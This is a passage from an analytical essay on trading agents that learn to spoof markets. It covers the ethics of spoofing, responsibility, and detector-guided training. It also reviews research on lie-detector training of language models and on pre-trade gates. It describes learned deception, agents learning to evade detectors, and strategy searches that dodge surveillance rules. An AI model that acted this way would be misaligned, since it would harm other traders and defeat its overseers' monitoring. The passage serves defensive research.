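How serious the harm is depends partly on who the victim is. A firm that trades in microseconds has chosen a risky business and can probably absorb a loss better than someone investing their savings. Spoofing such a firm is less bad for that reason, but it is still unacceptable.

Krawczyk considers whether spoofing could be justified as a defence against fast traders. Krawczyk applies the philosopher Thomas Carson's principle that a normally wrong act may be permissible if it is necessary to protect yourself from someone else's wrongdoing, and thinks spoofing meets neither condition. Large investors don't need to spoof, because they can split an order into pieces of random size and send them at random times. And fast traders who predict prices from public information are not deceiving anyone, so it is hard to see what they are doing wrong.

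Arnold could answer that disguising orders is expensive and that trading ahead of them raises costs for everyone else. Even if he is right, the defence covers only traders with real orders to protect, and Byrd's agent had none. An agent rewarded only for profit has no reason to limit its spoofing to self-defence.

### If honest orders disappear

Hersch argues that financial markets differ from poker mainly because they serve an economic purpose. An oil producer can use a futures market to fix a price today for oil it will sell next year. To do so quickly and cheaply, it needs speculators who are willing to trade at any time. Hersch argues that spoofing makes speculators' information less reliable, so they are less able to provide this service. In *Spoofing and its Regulation*, Fox, Glosten and Guan (2022) use financial economics and also conclude that spoofing is bad for society.

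The damage could spread even if the amount of spoofing stayed the same. In the earlier example of 100 market moments, 15 buy-heavy books were genuine and five were spoofs, so spoofs made up 25% of the total, below the 40% at which following them stops being profitable. If some large buyers stop showing their orders and the genuine signals fall to seven, the same five spoofs make up 42% of the total, and traders do better by ignoring large bids. The remaining honest bidders then find it harder to attract sellers, which gives them less reason to show their orders.

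If traders stopped using the order book, everyone would lose the information in it, including people the spoofer never misled. In Wang and Wellman's simulations, the largest losses came in markets where traders had stopped using the book. Who loses money to the first spoof matters much less if the whole market eventually loses.

It is uncertain whether honest bidders would withdraw. Krawczyk says that people who want spoofing legalised predict the opposite. They expect large investors to be safer when fast traders cannot tell a genuine large order from a spoof, so these investors might show more of their orders. Wang and Wellman's results cannot settle this because their traders chose how to price their orders, not whether to show them. In most of Wang and Wellman's markets, some traders kept reading the order book, which is evidence against a general collapse and also against Arnold's prediction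 that spoofing would drive out the traders it exploits. Cooper and colleagues, who favour allowing spoofing, admit that there is too little information for a firm conclusion about its net effect.

### Using other people's honesty

Another objection, which does not depend on these predictions, is that spoofers free-ride on genuine buyers. Genuine buyers make large bids believable, and they may pay a higher price as a result, since showing demand can push the price up before they have finished buying. Spoofers exploit this credibility without contributing to it.

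Cooper and colleagues would reply that nobody forced traders to rely on the order book. In their view, programs that make false inferences from it ought to lose money, because the losses push their owners to improve them or leave the market. They call this process "quality arbitrage" and think that a ban on spoofing would protect bad programs at the expense of good ones. They also consider the objection that burglary encourages people to buy better locks, and answer that fast traders, unlike burglars, make markets work better overall.

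Hersch points out that this defends the occupation and not the practice. Computer programmers are also useful to society, but that does not excuse those who hack into other people's systems. Quality arbitrage is also limited because it can eliminate only the mistakes that a better program would avoid, and even the best program will sometimes follow a spoof that looks like a genuine bid.

Spoofing exploits trust and can damage the order book. This is a stronger objection than deception alone, which would also make iceberging wrong, or the direct losses, which are offset by other traders' gains. It applies equally to learned and deliberate spoofing, because the bids can do the same harm however they were produced.

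### Can a simple learner deceive anyone?

As shown earlier, a Q-learning agent can meet several definitions of deception, including one that requires intention in a behavioural sense. Blame usually also requires that the deceiver could have understood what they were doing to someone and stopped. An agent with a table of at most 128 states cannot understand what it is doing to someone.

Cooper and colleagues describe a poker player who smiles after drawing a useless jack because it reminds him of his son. The other players think he has drawn the card he needed, so he has deceived them by accident. If he then noticed that he won more often when he smiled, and made a habit of it without working out why, the habit would exist because it misleads people. A learned spoof is like that habit. The agent places its first large bids at random and keeps placing them because they are profitable.

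We might not blame the player until somebody explained what was happening. After that, we would expect him to stop. We can't explain this to the agent, but we can explain it to the people who run it.

### Designers, deployers and supervisors

Cooper and colleagues argue that we can judge a trading program's actions as those of the people who designed, launched or oversee it. This is easy to accept for Coscia's programs, which did what he asked. For a learned policy, we should distinguish holding people responsible for the result from accusing them of deliberate deception. How much blame they deserve depends on what they could have foreseen and what they could have changed.

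The designer chooses the agent's reward, its possible actions and the market it trains in. Before Byrd's experiment, a well-meaning designer might reasonably have been surprised when an agent began to spoof. Surprise is a weaker excuse now that Byrd and Warlick have reported that profit-seeking agents can learn to spoof, and Cartea and colleagues have proved that spoofing can be the most profitable policy. A designer still cannot predict which orders will be spoofs, but is responsible for them anyway, just as someone who lets an untrained dog loose among sheep is responsible for what happens even if they could not have said which one it would chase.

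The firm that deploys the agent decides to run it, keeps the profits and can switch it off. The firm may have bought the agent from somebody else and know little about how it was trained, but it has the trading records and can check whether the agent makes most of its money while its large bids are open. Since the firm benefits most and can most easily stop the behaviour, it should usually bear the largest share of the responsibility.

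Supervisors watch the agent once it is trading. Cooper and colleagues propose that a trading strategy should meet three conditions:

- It should stay within its expected limits, with live monitoring to contain it if it does not.
- Its potential losses should be acceptable.
- It should reliably earn more than it costs to run.

Cooper and colleagues suggest monitoring measures such as profitability, the ratio of winning to losing trades and the number of orders sent. An agent that had spoofed steadily since its first day could look normal on all of these. They recognise that a prudent strategy may be unfair, and that even playing with a marked deck can be prudent.

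Byrd's agent might have failed the second condition, because it had rare but catastrophic losses. If its supervisors had noticed these losses when it was placing bids of 2,500 shares, and had cut the bids to 1,500 to reduce the risk, its average profit would have nearly doubled and it would have gone on spoofing. To catch a learned spoofer, supervisors need to watch what happens to other traders as well as to the firm. For example, they could compare how often others fill the agent's large and small orders, or check whether prices regularly rise just before it sells and fall just after.

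### The claim that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers argue that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias used in a 2004 article. We normally hold people responsible for what they knew about and could control. The designer of a learning agent did not write its policy, the deployer did not know what it had learned, and the supervisor saw only ordinary orders and cancellations. If all three excuses are valid, nobody is responsible for the spoofing, because the agent itself cannot be.

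The excuses are often not very good. Suppose the designer did not test for spoofing because the deployer was going to run its own tests, the deployer assumed that the designer had already checked, and the supervisor was told to watch only for large losses. Each could say that the problem was someone else's job, but each could also have asked who was checking for spoofing. All three share responsibility with the firm, which never assigned anyone to check. A firm also cannot excuse itself by saying that its agent is impossible to understand, because it chose to use that kind of agent.

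A real gap in responsibility could still occur. Suppose a firm tests its agents carefully in a simulated market and monitors how often other traders fill the agents' orders. After several weeks of live trading, two of the agents begin to split a spoof between them. The firm discovers this within a day and stops them. It is hard to blame anyone for that day's losses.

The firm still has obligations, though. If a bank pays money into your account by mistake, you have done nothing wrong, but you have to give it back. Likewise, the firm should return what its agents made from the spoof and find out how they learned to spoof. It is less clear whether the firm should also cover the rest of the misled traders' losses, which could be many times its profit. Arguably it should, because it chose to run a learning agent in the hope of making money, and other traders had no say in that. On the other hand,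 the traders who followed the order book were also taking a risk for profit, and Cooper and colleagues would say that they accepted the chance of being misled.

### What prevention should achieve

Someone who objects to the deception itself will want the agent to cause fewer false beliefs. In a simulated market, a researcher could measure this by comparing other traders' price forecasts with and without the agent's orders and counting the errors that favour the agent, however little money they cost anyone. Reducing the agent's bids from 4,000 shares to 400 would do little to answer the objection if the agent still was not trying to buy the shares.

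If spoofing is wrong because of the harm it does, the smaller bids could be real progress. The right test would measure how much other traders lose, how many worthwhile trades fail to happen and whether the order book still gives traders useful information. One firm's spoofs might barely affect the order book, but a hundred firms running similar agents could make it useless, so testing each agent alone could miss most of the harm.

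People who accept the comparison with bluffing need only ask whether the agent follows the rules and whether others have a real chance to accept its orders. Under a rule like the US ban, a single spoof is a violation even if nobody reacts to it. But an agent can follow such a rule and still mislead people, for example by making the order book lopsided with a large bid that it would prefer to have filled.

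Enforcing a rule can also hurt honest firms. Cooper and colleagues worry that a firm with a legitimate reason for cancelling many orders might plead guilty to spoofing because proving its innocence would reveal a valuable strategy. A firm using a learned policy might be unable to explain the cancellations even if it were willing to, because nobody there knew why the agent had made them. The easiest way to avoid suspicion would be to train the agent to produce order records that do not look like spoofing, but the agent could still deceive other traders just as much.

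## Training an agent with a spoofing detector

To discourage a trading agent from spoofing, Byrd used the scores of the detector he had trained on his scripted spoofer's orders. A score near 0 means that a sequence of 20 orders and cancellations does not look like spoofing, and a score near 1 means that it almost certainly does. He tried using the scores to change the agent's reward and, separately, to change how it picks its next action. In both cases the agent had the same six actions as the one that had learned to spoof.

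### Reducing the reward for suspicious profits

Reward shaping means changing the reward an agent receives in training in order to change what it learns. Whenever the agent sold its shares at a profit, Byrd reduced its reward according to the detector's score for its latest 20 orders and cancellations:

shaped reward = profit × (1 − score)

He did not scale down losses. If he had, a high score would have softened the agent's losses as well as its profits.

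In the ABC example, the spoofer made $8. The detector gave the fixed spoofing policy an average score of 0.842, which cuts the reward to $1.26. But an agent that sells immediately loses $4, so it is still better off placing the spoof bids. Even with a score of 1, the spoof would bring a reward of zero, less the small charges for sending orders. This kind of shaping can make a spoof nearly worthless but cannot punish it, so it works only if another strategy earns the agent a higher reward.

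Suppose an agent can make h honestly or s by spoofing. Shaping favours honesty only if

h > s × (1 − score).

If h is $1 and s is $8, the score has to be above 0.875 for honest trading to earn more reward. In the simulated market, the fixed honest policy made $517 a day and the unguided learner made $61,764 with bids of 2,500 shares, so the score would have to be above 0.99. The unguided learner's average score was 0.755, which would leave it a shaped reward of about $15,000 a day. However, that average covers all its actions, and only the scores at the moments of sale affect the reward. Byrd did not report those scores, and they may have been much closer to 1.

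The agent also has trouble telling why it loses reward. The yes-or-no questions that make up its state do not cover its recent cancellations, so two sales can look identical to it but bring very different rewards, and it can learn only the average reward. An honest sale soon after a suspicious sequence also loses reward.

### The shaping theorem

Byrd traces reward shaping to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, but they had a different aim. They wanted to give an agent extra rewards that would help it learn faster without changing which policy was best. They proved that a developer can do this by assigning a number Φ, called a potential, to every state and adding the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

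γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Over T steps, the extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the same.

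This guarantee doesn't help a developer who wants to stop an agent from spoofing. Suppose the developer gives a potential of −10 to the state in which the agent holds ABC shares and has large bids open, and zero to every other state. With γ = 0.9, placing the bids now reduces the agent's reward by 9. When the agent sells and leaves that state, its reward increases by 10, which is 9 when discounted to the time it placed the bids. The two changes cancel, so the estimated value of placing the bids still approaches 7.2.

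To change the best policy, a developer has to use a reward that the theorem doesn't cover. Ng and colleagues showed that any change other than adding a potential-based term or applying a positive linear transformation may alter which policy is best, unless the developer knows more about the environment. Jenner and colleagues strengthened this result by proving that potential-based terms are still the only additions that always preserve the best policy when the developer knows that some moves between states are impossible, as long as the agent may be able to choose among the remaining moves.

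Outside the theorem, the new best policy may not be the one the developer intended. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. Byrd's formula avoids this problem because it only shrinks profits and never creates a reward where there was none. But it favours the policy with the highest profit after a deduction for resembling the scripted spoofer, and that policy may or may not be honest trading.

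### Making suspicious actions less likely

Action reranking leaves the reward alone and changes the probabilities of the agent's possible actions just before it chooses one. Byrd's agent used Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, which favours actions with higher Q-values. Before each choice, he added every possible action in turn to the agent's recent history and asked the detector to score the result. He then multiplied each Q-value by one minus that score:

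P(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a) × (1 − score(a))] / Σ exp[Q(s, j) × (1 − score(j))]

The sum runs over all the actions j available in the state, and exp[x] means e to the power of x.

Suppose an agent that holds shares has three options, and the detector gives a score of 0.9 to placing large bids and 0 to the others.

| Action | Q-value | Score | Probability without reranking | Probability with reranking |
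|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place large bids | 3 | 0.9 | 84% | 27% |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 11% | 54% |
| Sell | 0 | 0 | 4% | 20% |

The Q-value for placing the bids falls from 3 to 0.3, and doing nothing becomes the most likely choice. But the agent still places the bids more than a quarter of the time. If doing nothing leaves it facing the same choice again, it will place the bids before it sells 57% of the time, compared with 95% without reranking. Even a score of 1 would only reduce the Q-value to zero, the same as for selling, and the agent would still place the bids first half the time.

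Multiplication also has the wrong effect on negative Q-values, because it raises them. If the Q-value for placing the bids were −2, the agent would place them 3.5% of the time without reranking. A detector score of 0.9 would raise the Q-value to −0.2 and the probability to 18%. An agent that makes money overall will probably end up with mostly positive Q-values, so this problem is more likely to matter early in training and in states where the agent expects a loss.

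The underlying difficulty is that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values. Adding 10 to all three Q-values in the table would therefore leave the unguided probabilities unchanged, but after that change, reranking would cut the probability of placing the bids to less than one in 10,000. The strength of the guidance thus depends on the size of the Q-values, which Byrd did not publish. If the agent's recent history already looks like spoofing, every option may receive a high score. With scores of 0.9 for all three actions, the probabilities would be 39%, 32% and 29%, and the agent would be choosing almost at random.

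Reranking and shaping also differ in their effect on the agent's Q-values. Shaping lowers the Q-values of suspicious actions during training. Reranking changes only which actions the agent takes, so its Q-table can still show that spoofing is profitable, and the agent might spoof again if a firm switched off the detector after training.

### Alternatives to multiplying

Byrd adapted reranking from research on agents that play text-based games. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. They multiplied the agent's preference for each action by the classifier's output for good behaviour minus its output for bad behaviour. That difference can be negative, so an action with a negative preference and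 a bad rating from the classifier could end up with a positive preference. Byrd's factor is never negative, which prevents this reversal but doesn't solve the problem with negative Q-values.

Their results show that reranking can change an agent's behaviour while lowering its reward, and that how much the behaviour changes depends on the classifier. In a game set in a post office, the agent lost some reward if it helped a customer. The reranked agent helped far more often than the others and earned about 40% of the highest score observed. In a game about a bank robbery, the classifier labelled some descriptions of good actions as bad, and the reranked agent preferred the good actions only some of the time.

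A developer can avoid the sign problem by subtracting a fixed penalty instead of multiplying. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that subtracts a set amount from an action's Q-value whenever a classifier labels the action harmful. In the example above, a penalty of 4 would reduce the probability of placing the bids from 84% to 9%. If the Q-value were −2, the same penalty would reduce the probability from 3.5% to less than 0.1%. Subtracting a penalty always lowers the Q-value, and its effect does not depend on where zero is on the Q-value scale.

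Mujtaba and colleagues instead mixed two sets of probabilities, one from an agent trained only to score points and one from a classifier that favoured harmless actions:

new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

With α = 0.8, an action that the classifier rules out has at most a 20% chance of being chosen. The agents were tested this way on ten text-based games, without being retrained. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and deception relative to an agent that acts at random.

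| Agent | Points | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 142 |
| Penalty subtracted during training | 27.7 | 98 |
| Equal mix of agent and classifier | 15.6 | 79 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9 | 65 |

The points for the last two rows are averages over agents steered away from different kinds of misconduct. The mixed agents deceived less than the agent with the penalty, but lost almost half their points. An agent controlled by the classifier alone scored no better than one acting at random. As a side effect of steering, agents that killed and physically harmed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offered a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one. A trading agent steered away from one kind of manipulation might likewise take up another, which supports Byrd's recommendation that firms use several detectors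 together.

### What the guided agents earned

Byrd trained and tested the guided agents in the same market as the unguided ones. These are his results, with profits in dollars a day.

| Trader under test | Average score | Its own profit | Each of the nine slower book-reading traders | Fastest book-reading trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 |
| Three-action learner | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 |
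| Fixed spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
| Six-action learner, unguided | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Six-action learner, reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 |
| Six-action learner, shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 |

Both methods reduced the average score by at least 90%, and the agent kept about a third of its profit. They also eliminated the unguided learner's rare but catastrophic losing days. Reranking gave a slightly lower score and a slightly higher average profit than shaping, but fewer unusually good days. Byrd concluded that the guided agents made good profits "without learning to spoof".

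The table understates the gap between the guided agents and the unguided learner. It gives the unguided learner's profit for bids of 2,500 shares, which is only about half of its best result. The guided agents earned less than a fifth of that best result.

The losses of the book-reading traders are harder to reconcile with the conclusion. Each of the nine slower ones lost about $1,700 a day beside an honest trader, but about $84,000 to $86,000 beside a guided agent, roughly 50 times as much. The unguided learner cost them far more, but the guided agent still cost them more than half as much as the fixed policy that Byrd had written to spoof. The detector's scores imply that guidance nearly eliminated spoofing, but these losses look more like the work of a spoofer at about half strength.

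The agents kept little of this money. The ten book-reading traders together lost about $768,000 a day when trading alongside the reranked agent, which made less than 3% of that. The reranked agent made about $21,500 more than the three-action learner, while the book-reading traders lost about $754,000 more, or $35 of extra losses for each extra dollar of profit. The figure is about $30 for the fixed spoofing policy compared with the fixed honest one. Guidance reduced the total harm, but not the book-reading traders' losses per extra dollar of the agent's profit.

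### Honest profits or unrecognised spoofing?

Some of the profit may have come from spoofing that the detector recognised, since neither score was zero. If profit rose in proportion to the score, an agent with a score of 0.043 would make about 6% as much as one with a score of 0.755. That share of the unguided learner's best result is about $6,900, less than a third of what the reranked agent made. The rest must have come from conduct that the detector classified as normal.

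That conduct could have been honest. Honest profit could exceed $400 to $500 a day, because the two honest traders who earned those amounts did not buy shares through waiting bids. An agent that waits to buy below the market price pays less for its shares, and Byrd had expected the guided agents to benefit from this flexibility. It is less clear that waiting could make trading 40 or 50 times as profitable.

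The losses of the book-reading traders do not settle the question either. These traders react to any large bid, including one from somebody who really wants the shares. Prices in this market tend to return to a fundamental value that the bid does not affect, so a trader who buys in response to a genuine bid may also lose money, even though nobody deceived it.

The agents may have gone on misleading other traders in ways the detector had not learned to recognise. The detector had learned from a single scripted program and received no information about the price or size of an order. Byrd acknowledged that guidance "can only inhibit behavior that it recognizes". He also used the same detector to train the agents and to grade them. Training an agent against a detector can teach it to evade the detector rather than stop the behaviour, so a low score after such training is weaker evidence of honesty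 than the same score before it.

A researcher could distinguish these explanations by hiding the agent's own waiting bids from the book-reading traders, leaving the rest of the market unchanged, and retraining the agent. An honest buyer would do at least as well as before, while an agent that relied on misleading those traders would lose most of its profit. This is Ward and colleagues' test for intention. Hiding the bids is cleaner than replacing the traders because it changes less of the market.

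If the profit did disappear, a researcher could use the simulator's record of every order to tell whether the reaction had been to false demand. They could count how often other traders filled the agent's bids and check whether it usually placed them while waiting to sell. An agent that bids in order to buy should place most of its bids when it holds no shares, and other traders should often fill them. It would also help to write a fixed policy that buys through waiting bids and never uses them to support a sale. Its profit would be a fairer benchmark than $517.

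### Training language models with lie detectors

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests more directly, in language models, whether training with a detector produces honesty. The models received a set of facts and a question related to one of them. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened lately, and the system's records show that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. An answer counted as deceptive only if it contradicted the facts. The dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer.

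Their detector was a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. When the detector flagged an answer, a simulated expert judged it and nearly always preferred the truth. When the detector didn't flag an answer, a simulated non-expert judged it and preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time. They then trained models to give the kind of answer these judges preferred.

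As with Byrd's shaped reward, the agent still earns the highest reward from misconduct that the detector misses. What the models learned depended heavily on how much the detector missed. The table shows three of the trained models.

| What the model learned from | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Its own new answers, scored by a reward model | 95% | 8% |
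| Its own new answers, scored by a reward model | 57% | 93% |
| A fixed set of paired answers | 82% | 15% |

Models that learned from their own answers were mostly honest if the detector caught at least 90% of lies. When it caught less than about 75%, they were deceptive more than 85% of the time. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers had less opportunity to explore, and were deceptive less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

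Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Cundy and Gleave found that with a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the rate of deception fell towards zero as they strengthened this penalty. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90%, because few lies went unnoticed anyway. They recommend combining an accurate detector, limited exploration and a strong penalty, and using a separate monitor, kept out of the training, to check whether the model has adapted.

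Byrd's agents met few of these conditions. The detector was very accurate on the scripted program's orders, but its accuracy on a learner's own methods is unknown. The agents learned entirely by trial and error. Byrd had an honest policy available but did not keep the agents close to it, and he did not check the result with a second detector. A developer could try penalising an agent for departing from the fixed honest policy, but a stronger penalty would probably bring the agent's profit closer to $517.

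### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave worked with fairly small models and were unsure whether the method would work for larger ones. Larger models tend to have more accurate lie detectors, but they also learn from fewer examples, so they might pick up on the few lies the detector misses. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, keeping the distance from the reference model roughly constant. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest.

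Larger reward models were better at favouring undetected lies, but only with less accurate detectors. The larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began, which seems to have outweighed this effect. Although a rate of 14% is still about one answer in seven, the result is encouraging for language models, whose developers have usually already trained them to be honest. It is less encouraging for a trading agent that starts with an almost empty table and has no honest behaviour to preserve.

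False alarms were a bigger problem. The false alarm rate stayed below 3% for most models when the detector caught 90% of lies and its training data resembled the data it was later applied to. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on a different set of questions, the detectors for one family of models flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. In another test, they trained the detector on other models' answers and applied it to answers from the model in training. At the most sensitive settings, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter model.

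These false alarms did not make the models less honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting every flagged answer without expert review, and the models ended up about as honest as before. But the researchers did not measure how the training affected the models' other abilities. In trading, if a detector wrongly gave high scores to a market maker's ordinary orders and cancellations, shaping would take away most of the reward for honest work.

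A detector's accuracy before training is also a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. *Did you lie?* (2026) compares lie detectors across models of different sizes without training any model against them. The lying models in that study had learned from transcripts of a model instructed to lie, and lies that arise in other ways could be easier or harder to detect. It is still unknown whether detectors also work better on larger models when training has produced the lying.

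Some researchers, like Byrd, put a detector's output directly into the reward. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes training a model to correct its false statements, with classifiers that read the model's internal activity and grade its retractions and corrections. The classifiers read the original model's activity, so training does not alter the activity on which the grades depend. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a reward that combines success at a task, such as a negotiation, with a penalty for deception over the whole conversation. The training system also tracks what the listener believes. A trading version could track the price forecasts of traders who read the order book and penalise an agent for making those forecasts less accurate, whether or not its orders looked like spoofing.

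### Making honesty pay more

All of these methods can still reward deception that the detector misses. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out how much a reward has to favour honesty for honesty to survive training. They considered a model that has to judge whether a computer program is correct. It can answer "correct", which the system rewards without checking, or report a bug with an example of the failure, which the system can check. When the program is faulty, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns a reward.

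Let b be the payment for the bluff, r the payment for a valid example, and p the share of the model's examples that are valid when training starts. As a first approximation, honesty survives if

p × r / b > 1.

If 70% of the model's examples are valid and the reward for bluffing is 1, the reward for a valid example has to be more than about 1.43. This condition has the same form as the one for Byrd's shaped reward, with the honest option on one side and the dishonest option on the other. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it on logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics problems, where bluffing meant claiming not to know the answer. No model trained above the threshold ended up bluffing.

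Below the threshold, the model could stay honest only if it got better at finding valid examples before it stopped trying. An experiment tested this by comparing the normal reward, which depended on real checking, with a lottery that rewarded reported bugs, or their equivalent in the puzzles, at random and at the same average rate. The lottery gave the model no reason to improve. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, the model stayed honest in five of the runs with the normal reward and in none with the lottery.

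Rewarding honest reports too heavily caused a different problem. When p × r / b was 3, two models began to report bugs that did not exist. After this training, the share of correct programs they recognised as correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

Bottman and Oblomkov found that it helped to start with a generous reward for honesty and reduce it once the model had improved. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way answered honestly at least 67% of the time throughout the later stage. Models that started with the lower reward fell to between 4% and 15%, and recovered to at most 47%.

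A trading agent could follow a similar schedule, training first in a market where honest strategies earn more than spoofing and only later in one with traders it could mislead. It would then enter the second market with some skill at honest trading. But its honest profit there would still have to exceed its potential profit from undetected spoofing, and in Byrd's market the gap between the two was enormous. Nobody appears to have tried this.

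## Removing the means and the incentive to spoof

A detector can steer an agent away only from spoofing that the detector recognises. Developers, exchanges and regulators could instead try to make spoofing impossible or unprofitable, which doesn't require recognising it. They could restrict the orders an agent can send, change its reward, or change how the market works. All of these measures also affect honest traders.

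### Banning or charging for cancellations

Byrd's three-action learner could not place or cancel waiting orders, so it never spoofed, and it still made a small profit. A firm could restrict all its agents in the same way, but they could then trade only at prices others were already offering, which rules out market making.

A milder rule would let agents place limit orders but not cancel them. In the ABC example, the spoofer would have to leave its bid for 4,000 shares in the book and might have to buy them all. An honest trader would run the same risk whenever bad news arrived, because it could not withdraw its bids. Wang and Wellman cite a Nasdaq study that found traders cancelled 95% of their limit orders and half of all orders lasted less than a second. The rule would also have to cover orders that expire by themselves, since the market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model spoofs without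 ever sending a cancellation. Even then, an agent could move prices with ordinary purchases and sales, as the agent that exploited its own price impact did.

Some researchers have proposed a fee for each cancellation. Suppose the fee is a tenth of a cent per share. The ABC spoofer cancels its 4,000 shares three times as the price climbs, so it pays $12. This cancels out the gain from the spoof, which turned a $4 loss into an $8 profit. The fee reduces the agent's profit directly, so a learning agent would take it into account without anyone having to label its orders as spoofing.

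The same fee could drive out market makers. One that cancels 95% of its orders cancels 19 for each one that fills, so it would pay 1.9 cents in fees per share traded but earn only one cent, half the ABC spread. Critics of cancellation fees make this objection and add that fees could slow a market's recovery from a crash.

### Checking orders before they reach the market

A pre-trade gate checks each order and can reject it before it reaches the exchange. US brokers already need some controls of this kind. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, tested stricter ones in a simulated market, now that brokers have begun to let AI agents place and cancel orders for customers. Their limits depend on the "reference depth", the typical quantity that other traders have waiting at the best bid and best ask. The strictest gate rejected an order if:

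- it was larger than twice the reference depth,
- it would bring the agent's waiting orders on that side of the book to more than twice the reference depth,
- it would put the agent's orders at a third price on that side,
- it would trade against one of the agent's own orders, or
- the agent had cancelled more than 90% of its recent orders.

The first experiment gave two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, legitimate tasks. Each model had to either buy 40 units cheaply or act as a market maker, making one decision per minute for 12 simulated minutes. Surveillance rules checked for three order patterns that resemble spoofing and for self-matches, in which a trader's new order trades against its own waiting order.

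The rules raised alerts in 15 of the 1,680 sessions. Every alert was for a self-match by a model acting as a market maker without a gate, and none was for spoofing. The table shows the market-making sessions with no gate and with the strictest gate. The last two columns give the average number of units that the model both bought and sold.

| Model and instructions | Sessions with alerts, no gate | Sessions with alerts, gate | Units traded, no gate | Units traded, gate |
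|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with a reminder about conduct | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with a reminder about conduct | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |

The gate removed the alerts but reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Most of that reduction was unrelated to self-matches. Of the 89 orders that the gate rejected, 63 broke the limit on price levels, because Sonnet tended to quote at several prices, and only 16 would have traded against its own orders. A gate that blocked only self-matches would probably have prevented all the alerts with a much smaller loss of trading. The one-sentence reminder also made Sonnet's self-matches rarer without clearly reducing its trading. Haiku traded less after the reminder and showed no clear benefit.

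These results are weak evidence about learned spoofing, because neither model had trained on trading profit. Sonnet refused, in all 240 attempts, to design a spoofing strategy for the simulator. An agent that learns only from profit has no such tendency to refuse. Automated searches, including one that used reinforcement learning, found strategies that gained from other traders' reactions without triggering the conduct rules.

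### Why a gate can guarantee zero alerts

After the first step of the ABC spoof, there are 300 shares at each of the best prices, so the reference depth is 300. The gate limits an agent's bids in the book to a total of 600 shares. One of the surveillance rules raises an alert when an agent's cancelled bids add up to at least three times the reference depth, which here is 900 shares. An agent subject to this gate therefore cannot trigger that alert, whatever its intent.

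Nandi and colleagues prove this for any gate whose limit is lower than the detector's threshold. When the gate accepts the last order in a group, the total is within the limit. After that, the total can only shrink as other traders fill the orders or the agent cancels them, so it can never reach the threshold. A spoofer that always bid for 600 shares would never break this rule. Its bids would raise the ABC book's imbalance from zero to 0.23, which is less than the 0.67 in the original example but still misleading.

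The orders a gate rejects are more informative. An agent that keeps trying to bid for 4,000 shares just before it sells looks very different from one that occasionally quotes at too many prices. But this evidence may not last if the agent is still learning. Rejected orders earn nothing, so the agent will come to favour orders the gate accepts, and its record of attempts will look clean as well.

The effect of a size limit depends on how traders react to large orders. In Nandi and colleagues' own simulator, where larger orders usually have larger effects, the highest gains their searches found were roughly 40% lower under a cap of twice the reference depth. They also placed orders in ABIDES, which Byrd helped develop and where prices move only because other traders act. There, orders totalling six times the reference depth moved the price no further in the first second than orders equal to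 that depth. If real markets behave like ABIDES, a cap of twice the reference depth removes little of the benefit of spoofing.

A tighter cap removes more spoofing but also harms honest traders. A cap equal to the reference depth shut out the larger of the honest market-making programs almost entirely, and a program buying on a fixed schedule completed 20 percentage points less of its order.

### Fines large enough to matter

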